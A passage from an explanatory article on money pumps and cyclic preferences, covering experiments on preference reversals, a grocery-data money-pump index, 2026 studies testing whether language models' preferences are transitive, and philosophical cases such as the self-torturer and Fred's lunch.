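where P is the probability of each choice. The person with three moods is exactly at the limit. Someone who made each of these choices 90% of the time would have a total of 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could explain.

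A researcher still has to allow for chance. If the person with three moods makes each comparison 20 times, she might easily follow the cycle 14 times in each. Her three proportions would then add up to 2.1, which is over the limit but too close to it to be good evidence. Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that transitive preferences could explain the data from many of them.

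More recent studies have looked for cycles that survive this kind of scrutiny. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2022), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times as evidence of how strong a preference is, separate from how often someone acts on it, because people take longer to choose between options they like almost equally. In two datasets, they attributed 19% and 14% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity to genuinely intransitive preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, designed sets of three gambles in which the first was more likely than not to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. They found cycles in the direction expected if people choose whichever gamble is likelier to pay more. People who choose this way are reasoning much like the tenant who counted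 aspects.

Genuine cycles therefore seem to exist, but to be much rarer than a simple count of inconsistent choices would suggest. This matters less to a dealer than to a psychologist, because a dealer can profit from inconsistent choices even without a cycle. Suppose a myopic person's ranking of two stamps varies from hour to hour. A dealer can offer to swap whichever stamp she has for the other, for a cent, and wait until she accepts. She will keep paying even though she has no cyclic preferences. Like the saver, she loses because her preferences change.

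### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Researchers tried out money pumps using a more reliable inconsistency called preference reversal. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the early experiments, many of which included this pair of bets.

| | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | Win $4 (35 chances in 36) | Lose $1 |
| Long shot | Win $16 | Lose $1.50 (25 chances in 36) |

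Participants first choose which bet they would rather play. Later they see each bet alone and state the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenter then makes a random offer. If it is at least as high as her stated price, the participant sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays the bet. This encourages honest answers, because asking for more than the bet is worth to her can't raise the offer and may make her miss a good one.

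Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in 1971. In their experiment with real payments, 32% of all responses followed this pattern, and only 5% were inconsistent in the opposite direction. Their paper *An Extended Replication in Las Vegas* reports the same pattern among casino gamblers.

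In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that people had answered carelessly because little money was at stake, but the reversals persisted when participants played for real money. About 70% of those who chose the safe bet in that condition priced the long shot higher, compared with 56% of those who chose it when participants received a fixed payment.

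Braga shows that this apparent increase depends on the measure. As a share of all responses, such reversals fell slightly, from 29% to 26%, because fewer people chose the safe bet. With real money, 32% of those who priced the long shot higher chose the safe bet, while 46% of those who priced the safe bet higher chose the long shot, so the usual asymmetry is gone on that measure. Random mistakes would produce some reversals in both directions, so Braga treats only a systematic difference between the two directions as a challenge to the theory of rational choice.

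Later work attributes more of the preference reversals to random error. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that stable preferences with random errors could explain the data when participants had a financial reason to report their preferences truthfully. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that this explanation fails for choices between purely hypothetical gambles, but isn't ruled out when people see the gambles played, even if they aren't paid.

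Even systematic reversals needn't involve a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but values it at $3 and the long shot at $5. If her prices and her choice express the same preferences, she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, is indifferent between the long shot and $5, prefers $5 to $3, and is indifferent between $3 and the safe bet. Her preferences are then intransitive. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people value a bet differently depending on the question. In their view, people who are asked for a price start from the size of the prize and don't reduce it enough for the chance of losing, but they pay more attention to the chances when asked to choose.

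### People traded round the cycle

An experimenter can take money from such a person under either explanation. He sells her the long shot for $5, lets her swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3. She agrees to each trade and ends up with no bet and $2 less. Each round costs her the difference between her two prices.

In an early interview, one participant preferred the safer of two bets but priced it at 400 points and the other at 550. When the interviewer pressed him, he would not lower the second price, because the bet wasn't worth less to him. At those prices, he would have lost 150 points in every round of a pump.

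Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, traded with participants in this way. The gaps between people's prices shrank, so each round cost them less, but many still reversed their preferences. In Chu and Chu (1990), *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, about three rounds of losses eliminated reversals. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that these participants also avoided the inconsistency with new pairs of bets.

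Loomes and colleagues stress that Chu and Chu compelled inconsistent participants to make the losing trades, which was unusually harsh. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to being pumped, not that they would have accepted the trades if they had been free to refuse. A person who states $5 as her lowest selling price may also be unwilling to pay $5, since people usually ask more for a thing than they would pay for it.

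Cherry and Shogren later taught participants about money pumps with hypothetical examples, and the results suggest that people can also learn to be consistent without losing money. In related experiments with real losses, people became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the long shot, not by changing their choices. This supports Lichtenstein and Slovic's view that the prices were the source of the inconsistency.

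Without a pump, people have little reason to change. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated that inconsistent answers in one of the earlier experiments had cost participants less than a cent per decision on average. Braga replies that this is a minimum, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a participant. But even a cost several times larger would be far less than the $2 a round in the example.

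In an experiment by Cox and Grether, people sold bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds their prices generally agreed with their choices. Loomes and colleagues suspect that this had little to do with people learning what they really preferred. The seller who asked least sold at the second-lowest asking price, so the price everyone saw was usually below what most people had asked. If people who are unsure of a bet's value move their asking prices towards the prices they see, their asking prices will fall. Prices for the long shot have further to fall, so reversals become rarer. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to separate these effects, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not decline.

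### Measuring a pump from shopping records

An economist can also calculate how much money a dealer could have taken from someone, without trading with her, from records of what she bought and at what prices. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) does this with a money-pump index. The example below uses figures from *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026), with apples and pears as the two goods.

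| | Apple | Pear | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

In each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's basket and saved a dollar, so she seems to prefer the first basket in the first week and the second basket in the second. No single ranking explains both purchases if she always likes having more money to spend on food.

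Suppose a trader starts with one apple and two pears. In week 1 he sells them to a shopper for $5 and buys two apples and a pear at the market for $4. In week 2 he sells her those for $5 and buys one apple and two pears at the market for $4. He now has the fruit he started with and $2 more. The shopper could have bought the same two baskets for $2 less in the opposite order.

The index divides the trader's profit by what the shopper spent. If she buys basket x₁ at prices p₁, x₂ at prices p₂, and so on up to xₙ, and these purchases form a cycle, it is

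[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] ÷ [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ],

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. In the example, the index is $2 divided by $10, or 20%.

Echenique and colleagues applied the money pump index to two years of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, so that a household stocking up one week wouldn't look inconsistent the next, then searched for cycles of two, three or four purchases. All but 98 of the households had at least one cycle, but the typical household had only three, out of about 95,000 possible cycles. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average of $213 a month on food. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households tended to have a higher index.

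Some of these cycles may come from errors in the data. The stores recorded the price on the shelf, but some customers used coupons. When Echenique and his colleagues allowed for errors as large as the variation in coupon discounts, none of the cycles was large enough to reject the hypothesis that the household was rational. They could reject it for about 5% of the cycles only when they assumed errors a fifth as large. They acknowledge that their test tends to miss real violations. The test also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in both periods.

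It is harder to say how often to expect cycles. When Echenique and his colleagues simulated 494 households that divided their budgets between foods at random, only three or four had a cycle. Real households were inconsistent far more often, though by small amounts. The researchers think random shopping is a poor benchmark because it can look very close to rational. A household can also have good reasons for buying differently from month to month, such as a visit from relatives. Grouping different products together can also create a cycle that wasn't in the original purchases.

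The choice of summary also matters. With 26 purchases there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed in a comment on the article that computing the average or median index over all cycles is impractical for large datasets. They proposed the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find quickly. Lanier and colleagues calculate the most a trader could make from the whole series of purchases. This total can be positive even for a shopper whose purchases fit a single ranking, because she might still have saved money by buying the same baskets in a different order.

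The index measures, in dollars, how inconsistent these households' purchases were. It is at most an upper limit on what a trader could have made from a particular cycle. Echenique and colleagues call the trader a fictional character, and no trader took anything from the households. He would have needed to know what each household was going to buy and to trade groceries at shelf prices without any costs.

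### Whether competition protects people

Real money pumps seem to be rare. Loomes and colleagues say that people usually encounter open money pumping only in confidence tricks, and that they probably protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by having consistent preferences.

Competition between dealers may protect them too. The saver in the earlier example paid $10 to exchange $100 due on day 1 for $150 due on day 2, and on day 1 paid another $10 to change back. If a second dealer were in business on day 1, he would gladly pay her $140 in cash for the claim to $150 the next day, and she would prefer that to the $90 she would net from the first dealer. The first dealer would then have exchanged a claim to $150 for a claim to $100 plus a $10 fee. Foreseeing this, he wouldn't offer the first swap at that price.

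Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved more generally in *Safety in Markets* that people in a competitive market never make a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with, even if they plan inconsistently and whatever they believe about what they will do later. A dealer with no rivals could still exploit the same people. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences are separable across time, which fits the saver but not someone whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment. For the stamp collector, competition might only lower the fee for each swap.

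It also helps less when people misjudge what they are buying. In *Money Pumps in the Market* (2008), Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler showed how a trader can profit from people who decide by looking at a small sample. Suppose a ticket has an even chance of paying $10 or nothing, and people value it by asking one previous buyer what happened. Those who hear of a win will pay almost $10, and those who hear of a loss will sell for almost nothing, so a trader can buy from the second group and sell to the first.

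Spiegler had applied similar reasoning to useless medical treatments in *The Market for Quacks* (2006), where patients judge each treatment by a single story. If half of all patients recover anyway, a patient who hears one story about each of ten treatments is almost certain to hear of at least one success. Rivals can lower the price of a useless treatment, but each new rival also gives patients another chance to hear a convincing story. Competition therefore protects people best when a rival can profit by offering a better deal that they will recognise as better.

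### Language models

Three studies from 2026 tested the preferences of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The studies addressed different questions, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether these preferences are transitive.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, or adopting different policies. They fitted a single ranking to each model's choices on each topic, and these rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They also report that the models passed transitivity checks, but give no figures. They showed every pair in both orders and combined the answers, so any tendency to pick the first option would largely cancel out.

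A ranking can predict nearly all of a model's choices and still leave some cycles among the rest. The study also gives a reason to doubt that a model would act on these preferences in other settings. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that good work would bring about a particular outcome, and the models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked high than for those they had ranked low.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investments that differed only in expected return and risk. Whenever a model preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, they checked whether it preferred the first to the third. Ten models did at least 96% of the time, including four that always did. The lowest rate was 86%.

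However, the way Buchanan and Foster presented the investments made a large difference. When the two options were identical, many models strongly favoured one position, and several chose it almost every time. Adding a third investment, clearly worse than both, changed how strongly every model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster had corrected for position before they tested transitivity, so the high scores exclude the effect of position. They conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this affects its choices mainly when it is close to indifferent. In those cases, someone who controlled the order of the options could steer the model's choice.

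In September 2026, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested seven language models on four sets of questions and found more intransitivity than noise could explain in every model on every set (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*). The models had to judge which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each set had 50 items, and every model compared every pair many times, with four wordings and in both orders. The result held when they analysed each wording and order separately.

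Their test, strong stochastic transitivity, was stricter than the others. It requires a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. A model that chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time fails this test, although it has no cycle and would pass Buchanan and Foster's. Some of the failures were cycles. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The size of the effect varied widely, and for one model's judgements about city populations it was tiny.

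Like Regenwetter and his colleagues, Chawla and colleagues explain the results by a mixture of transitive rankings. A model may answer from one ranking one time and another the next. On the factual questions, the variation looks more like confusion than a difference in values. One model's main ranking put Denver 41st among the 50 cities, but some of its other rankings put it third, close behind New York.

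The three sets of results are therefore compatible. A model can have a ranking that predicts most of its choices, seldom form a full cycle, and still deviate from that ranking in ways that a sensitive test will detect. None of the studies included the strongest models of 2026, and none traded with a model. Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a money pump to take wealth from the person a model acts for. For that to work, the model would have to choose in a cycle, or change its ranking, while it could see its earlier trades. All three studies put each choice to the model separately, so they did not test this.

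## Cases in which cyclic preferences seem reasonable

Experiments can show that someone's preferences form a cycle, but not whether the cycle is a mistake. Several philosophers have described people whose cyclic preferences seem to come from caring about sensible things. Anyone who thinks rationality requires transitivity has to show either that such a cycle disappears when we describe the options properly, or that at least one of the preferences in it is unreasonable.

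### Refusing the mountains

The traveller who goes mountaineering only to avoid being a coward comes from the philosopher John Broome, who called him Maurice. As we saw, his cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives the ranking that results:

home after turning down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home after turning down mountaineering.

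The economist Amartya Sen gave a similar example. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and his host gets the other. He takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But he takes the small apple over the big one, because it would be rude to leave his host with the small one. Taking the big apple rudely and taking it politely are different outcomes, so his preferences aren't cyclic either.

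If these redescriptions are right, neither man is an example of a reasonable cycle. Their choices between pairs look cyclic, but their preferences aren't.

Transitivity rules out no choices unless rationality limits which differences a person may care about, as we saw with resolute choice. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses this point against followers of David Hume who hold that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. For transitivity to rule out any choices, they must accept such a limit, which makes some single preferences irrational.

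James Dreier proposed a test that relies more on Maurice's own preferences. We ask him to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down only Rome. If he would rather stay at home, he does care about what he turned down, and his choices make sense. Mamou objects that someone could make the same three choices for a different reason. His "Mauricette" loves skiing and Rome, but Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she fails the test because the outcome we need to split in two is Rome, not staying at home.

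### Fred's lunch

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) gives an example of a cycle that he thinks we shouldn't redescribe. Fred can have a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4, or a saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6. He hardly notices a price difference of $2, but one of $4 matters to him. Baumann assigns the following values to the differences between the lunches.

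| | Difference in taste | Difference in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti instead of pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca instead of spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza instead of saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. Two improvements in taste of 0.3 add up to one of 0.6, but saving $4 matters more than twice as much to Fred as saving $2. If it mattered only twice as much, the last total would be −0.598, and Fred would prefer the saltimbocca to the pizza.

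Baumann accepts that preferences should be transitive when only one thing matters, such as the taste of a piece of fruit, or when the differences on every aspect add up. He thinks most important choices aren't like this. If he is right, a person can have cyclic preferences over as few as three everyday options without being irrational. He doesn't claim that rationality ever requires such preferences.

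The natural reply is that Fred should first work out how good each lunch is, taking account of its price, and only then compare them. This would give him three numbers, which can't form a cycle. Baumann answers that an option has no value by itself, because we can only judge how desirable it is compared with something else. He also denies that Fred could find the best lunch by considering all three together, since that would still mean comparing them in pairs. In his view, Fred should just pick one.

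This may be true of some things people value, but money is a poor example. Fred wants money for what it will buy later, and the saltimbocca costs him $4 more than the pizza whether or not he considered spaghetti in between. If losing $4 matters to him, it is hard to see how losing $2 twice could matter so little each time.

Redescribing each lunch to include its alternative would remove the cycle. Spaghetti when the alternative is pizza would be a different outcome from spaghetti when the alternative is saltimbocca, so Fred's three comparisons would involve six outcomes, none of which appears twice. Baumann points out that these comparisons can't form a cycle, but they can't form a transitive ranking either. And unlike Maurice, Fred has no reason to make the distinction, because his spaghetti tastes the same and costs the same whatever he turned down.

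### The self-torturer

The best-known case is in Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out all the settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He can then leave it there or turn it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. If he went up to 1,000, he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give all the money back to return to 0.

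The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* compares him to people who like to eat but care about their appearance. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, adds the example of a smoker who would always rather quit after one more cigarette.

Redescribing the settings doesn't remove the cycle, because the man cares only about money and pain, and setting 500 hurts just as much whether the alternative is 499 or 501. His critics therefore argue that he is wrong to want every step.

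Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that some neighbouring settings must differ in how they feel, even if the self-torturer can't tell by comparing them once. Suppose he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He will describe settings 0 and 1,000 very differently, so how often he uses each description must change between some neighbouring settings. For example, he might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. He should take this as evidence that the second hurts slightly more. At some point, the extra pain he should expect from a step will outweigh the extra money.

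Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now. What he would say about a setting on other occasions doesn't create a difference he can feel.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives an argument that doesn't rely on such reports. In it, other people control a similar machine, and no money is involved. Suppose a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results decides the victim's setting in one of two ways.

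| Result | 1 | 2 | ... | 999 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 1 | ... | 998 | 999 |
| Second lottery | 1 | 2 | ... | 999 | 1,000 |

If no single step makes the victim worse off, then he is no worse off with the second lottery, whichever result comes up. But the second lottery is clearly worse for him, because it replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no pain with the same chance of the worst pain and leaves every other chance as it was. So we can't believe both that no step makes him worse off and that it is permissible to do something that is certain not to make him worse off.

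The same reasoning applies if each setting comes with its payment. For every result, the self-torturer would prefer the second lottery's outcome, although that lottery only replaces a chance of staying at 0 with an equal chance of being rich and in agony. He could keep his cyclic preferences by refusing to compare lotteries result by result. Baumann accepts a restriction of this kind for people with such preferences.

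Neither argument identifies the first bad step. In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson explains this by comparing the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but that can't be true of every grain. In Elson's simple model, each payment adds 5 units of value and the pain at setting n subtracts about 1.333ⁿ units. The first ten steps are then worth taking and the later ones are not, and from setting 16 onwards the man would rather be back at 0. Real pain doesn't come with exact figures, so it is vague where the steps stop being worthwhile, but it can still be false that the next step is always worth taking for $10,000.

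Tenenbaum and Raffman object that such a view gives the wrong advice about single offers. In their example, Barry has back pain as bad as the pain at some high setting on the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will make his pain imperceptibly worse, and they will never repeat the offer. It seems reasonable for him to accept, but if the corresponding step on the dial is a bad trade, so is the injection. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the self-torturer must stop somewhere before the end, but that he doesn't have to refuse any particular step. His aim of avoiding a life of pain is vague, and he can achieve it by stopping at any of many points.

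Barry's choice is the strongest reason to think the cycle is reasonable, though the lottery gives reason to doubt the same judgement when it is applied to every step. If the argument succeeds, two ordinary aims are enough to produce a reasonable cycle, and a person can't always do well by taking whichever option he prefers at each moment. Even then, following the cycle wouldn't be justified. Tenenbaum and Raffman themselves think it would be irrational to go up to 1,000, pay everything back to return to 0, and then start again.

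Baumann's view doesn't allow this cycle. He says a good option is always preferable to a neutral one, and a neutral one to a bad one, so the members of a reasonable cycle must be all good or all bad. If setting 0 with no money is neutral, then setting 10 with $100,000 is good, and setting 1,000 is bad even with the money. Somewhere between settings 10 and 1,000, the self-torturer gives up a good option for one that isn't good.

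### From agony to mild pain

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use a similar series to argue for a more radical conclusion. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes Rachels's version, in which one person could have any of the following experiences.

| Outcome | Length | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | Excruciating |
| B | 100 years | Slightly less intense than in A |
| C | 10,000 years | Slightly less intense than in B |
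| ... | ... | ... |
| Z | 10⁵⁰ years | Slightly less intense than the mild pain in Y |

Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because a slight relief doesn't make up for a hundred times as much suffering. But A seems worse than Z.

Rachels (1998) concludes that "all things considered better than" is not transitive, which is a claim about which outcomes are better, regardless of what anyone prefers. Temkin suggests this could be true because different factors may matter in different comparisons, and a large enough difference in degree may amount to a difference in kind. Length could then determine which of B and C is better, while intensity determines which of A and Z is better.

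Broome thinks betterness has to be transitive, because being better means having more goodness, just as being taller means having more height. Baumann points out that a person's preferences could still form a cycle, since she can prefer the worse of two options without knowing that it is worse. But on Broome's view, at least one preference in any such cycle is for an option that isn't better, and she might change it if she knew more. If Rachels is right, someone who judged every pair correctly and always preferred the better outcome would have cyclic preferences. Rachels's case would therefore establish much more than Fred's or the self-torturer's.

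To keep betterness transitive, we have to reject either one of the 25 steps or the judgement that A is worse than Z. Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, argues that we shouldn't trust all of these judgements. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by another. Tversky expected his students to do this with small differences in the chance of winning. Someone who ignores the slight relief at each of the 25 steps will end up ignoring the whole difference between agony and mild pain. The judgement about A and Z is doubtful too, because 10⁵⁰ years is roughly 10⁴⁰ times the age of the universe, and nobody can imagine how bad that much mild pain would be.

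Kagan (2015), in *The Costs of Transitivity*, agrees with Temkin that these judgements conflict with transitivity. But he would mostly keep transitivity, though an example involving infinity troubles him. Keeping it seems better here, because our judgements about such lengths of time are likely to be unreliable. Maurice's solution doesn't work in this case, because B hurts equally whether the alternative was A or C.

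### One act under two descriptions

José Luis Bermúdez thinks a person can reasonably prefer each of two options to the other, depending on how she describes them. He calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, and Macbeth is one of his examples. Macbeth would rather do his duty to King Duncan than murder him. But he would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution. He knows that taking the throne means murdering Duncan, so he prefers sparing Duncan under one pair of descriptions and killing him under the other.

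Bermúdez argues that this can be a rational response to a complicated situation, as long as the descriptions are consistent with each other and don't rest on false beliefs. If he is right, someone could steer a reasonable person by changing how she describes her options, without changing their order. Lady Macbeth does much the same to her husband when she calls his hesitation cowardice.

Splitting outcomes doesn't remove this conflict, because killing Duncan is both a murder and a bold bid for the throne whatever the alternative, whereas staying at home is cowardly for Maurice only when he could have gone mountaineering.

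Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, doubts that Macbeth has two opposite preferences and suggests that Macbeth may just have conflicting desires, one of which outweighs the other when he kills Duncan. Bermúdez takes Macbeth's remorse as a sign that he still prefers to spare Duncan. Dohrn replies that Macbeth may have changed his mind after the murder, or may still have the desire that was outweighed.

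Dohrn also distinguishes between forming preferences rationally and having preferences that can guide a rational choice. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean can save a man from unjust punishment by turning himself in, but a community depends on him. He spends a night considering the choice under different descriptions, which is a sensible way to do justice to both sides. But if he still preferred each option to the other in the morning, he would prefer the other option whichever he chose. Bermúdez considers ordinary cyclic preferences irrational for this reason, so his defence of quasi-cyclical ones seems to fail by his own standard.

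Bermúdez also recommends redescription to people like the saver who gives up $150 tomorrow for $100 today. The saver could think of waiting as resisting temptation. Dohrn agrees that this might work, but only if the saver's new preference for waiting replaces her old preference for taking the $100. If she kept both, she would have no more reason to wait than to take the $100.

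## Whether being exploitable shows that an agent is irrational

Fred may have a sensible reason for each of his lunch preferences, but a dealer who knew them could charge him for going round the cycle. Someone could accept this and still deny that Fred is irrational.

1. In some possible situation, an otherwise rational agent with cyclic preferences will knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free.
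2. It is irrational to do that.
3. If an agent's preferences force her to do something irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
4. So cyclic preferences are always irrational.

The Upfront Money Pump supports the opening claim for agents who choose by backward induction. Gustafsson uses the name "Principle of Unexploitability" for the claim that paying is irrational, and "Principle of Preferential Invulnerability" for the claim about every situation.

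Under Unexploitability, an agent who knows what offers are coming must not follow a plan that leaves her with A− if she could keep A by walking away from all of the exploiter's offers. She can still pay for something she can no longer have for free, or lose money to a dealer who hid part of his scheme, without violating the principle.

A broader principle, that it is always irrational to end up with one thing when one could have had another that one preferred, would beg the question. It would make the professor irrational whichever of the three contracts he took, even if no dean exploited him. Anyone who thinks cyclic preferences can be reasonable would reject it. They could more easily accept the narrow principle, because A− is just contract A with a fee, and a person with cyclic preferences has no more reason to want the fee than anyone else.

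Preferential Invulnerability rules out the defence that the agent will never meet an exploiter. Gustafsson thinks there is no rational luck, so whether the professor's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whether his dean is honest.

### Rare exploiters

The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point about bets like Ramsey's rain tickets, in a passage that Levy quotes. Lewis granted that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that people can refuse to do business with them. He thought the bets mattered because a person who would accept them has two contradictory opinions about what the same transaction is worth.

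This diagnosis is open to doubt even for bets. Rabinowicz (2014) points out in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that the value of a whole needn't be the sum of the values of its parts. For example, someone who already has a knife gains more from adding a fork than a second knife, even if a knife is more useful on its own. So someone can like each of several bets but dislike the whole set without making a logical mistake.

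The diagnosis is even harder to apply to the professor, who has only one opinion about each pair of contracts. His opinions conflict only if preferring A to B and B to C commits him to preferring A to C, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Getting rid of a cycle may also leave an agent worse off than keeping it. Suppose the tenant who counts aspects can compare two flats in a minute, and a more careful method would take her ten hours. If a dealer exploits her only once in her life, for $60, she may be better off keeping her quick method. Gustafsson can accept this, because his argument isn't meant to show that avoiding cycles is useful. An athlete's exaggerated belief in her chances may likewise help her to win without being rational.

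### Situations in which every choice is faulty

Preferential Invulnerability also assumes that someone with faultless preferences never faces a situation in which every choice is irrational. If such situations exist, being forced into an irrational choice doesn't show that an agent's preferences are flawed.

Suppose a stranger offers to pay a woman whatever number of dollars she writes on a card, with no upper limit. Whatever she writes, she would have preferred a larger number. If taking less than one could have had is irrational, then every choice she can make is irrational, even though there is nothing wrong with preferring more money. It seems better to say that the problem comes from the offer, or that some of her choices must be permissible.

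A defender of cyclic preferences could say that the professor is in a similar position. He violates Unexploitability if he pays the dean, but if he refuses, he can expect to end up with contract B, which he likes less than A minus the fee.

However, everyone who wants more money has trouble with the card, while the dean's offers are harmless to anyone who ranks the contracts in an ordinary way. Someone who prefers A to B and C, for example, will refuse all three offers and keep A. This is a reason to blame the professor's preferences for his trouble, but not a conclusive one. Someone who has made two promises and can't keep both is in trouble because he cares about keeping promises, but we don't conclude that he should care less about keeping them.

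### A sure loss for a careful bettor

Rabinowicz designed one of the money pumps that work on agents who look ahead, but he denies that being exploited by it proves an agent irrational. He thinks we can judge a preference or belief both by its consequences and by whether the person has good grounds for it. A belief that makes someone lose money may still be the one her evidence supports.

His example, from the philosopher David Christensen, concerns someone with reason to distrust her future beliefs. Suppose a woman knows there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her tonight. If that happens, tomorrow she will be only 50% confident of a claim that, given her evidence, deserves 75% confidence. A bookmaker offers her two bets today.

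- **A bet on the brainwashing:** it costs $1 and pays $5 if she is brainwashed.
- **A bet on the claim:** it costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true. If the brainwashing doesn't happen, he cancels the bet and refunds her.

Both prices are fair by her present beliefs, since a fifth of $5 is $1 and three-quarters of $20 is $15. If the brainwashing happens, the bookmaker will come back tomorrow and offer her $10 for a bet that pays him $20 if the claim is true. She will think that price fair too, because she will then be only 50% confident of the claim. The table, adapted from Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, shows what happens if she accepts every offer.

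| | Bet on the brainwashing | Bet on the claim | Tomorrow's sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainwashed, claim true | Gains $4 | Gains $5 | Loses $10 | Loses $1 |
| Brainwashed, claim false | Gains $4 | Loses $15 | Gains $10 | Loses $1 |
| Not brainwashed | Loses $1 | Refund | No offer | Loses $1 |

Refusing today's bets won't help her if the bookmaker is going to make tomorrow's offer anyway. There is a one-in-five chance that she will then sell for $10 something that is worth $15 by her present beliefs. His offer therefore already costs her $1 on average, and today's bets only make that loss certain. If he adds a bonus of ten cents for each bet, she has a reason to accept them all, and she loses 70 or 80 cents whatever happens. The philosopher Brian Skyrms devised this use of a persistent bookmaker.

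She could protect herself by lowering her confidence in the claim today to the level it would have after the brainwashing. But that would mean adopting a doubt now because she expects someone to force it on her later. Rabinowicz concludes that her present beliefs can be rational even though they expose her to a foreseeable loss.

One could reply that the loss does reveal something irrational, namely what she will believe tomorrow. That seems right, but we can't tell from the bets alone whether today's belief or tomorrow's is at fault. We also need to know about the brainwashing.

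Rabinowicz concedes that the professor's case is different, because the bettor expects her beliefs to get worse while the professor expects his preferences to stay the same. The bettor's case refutes the general claim that a foreseeable sure loss proves one's present attitudes irrational, but it doesn't show that the professor's preferences are rational. Gustafsson's argument concerns only agents like the professor, whose preferences don't change.

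### Lack of unity over time

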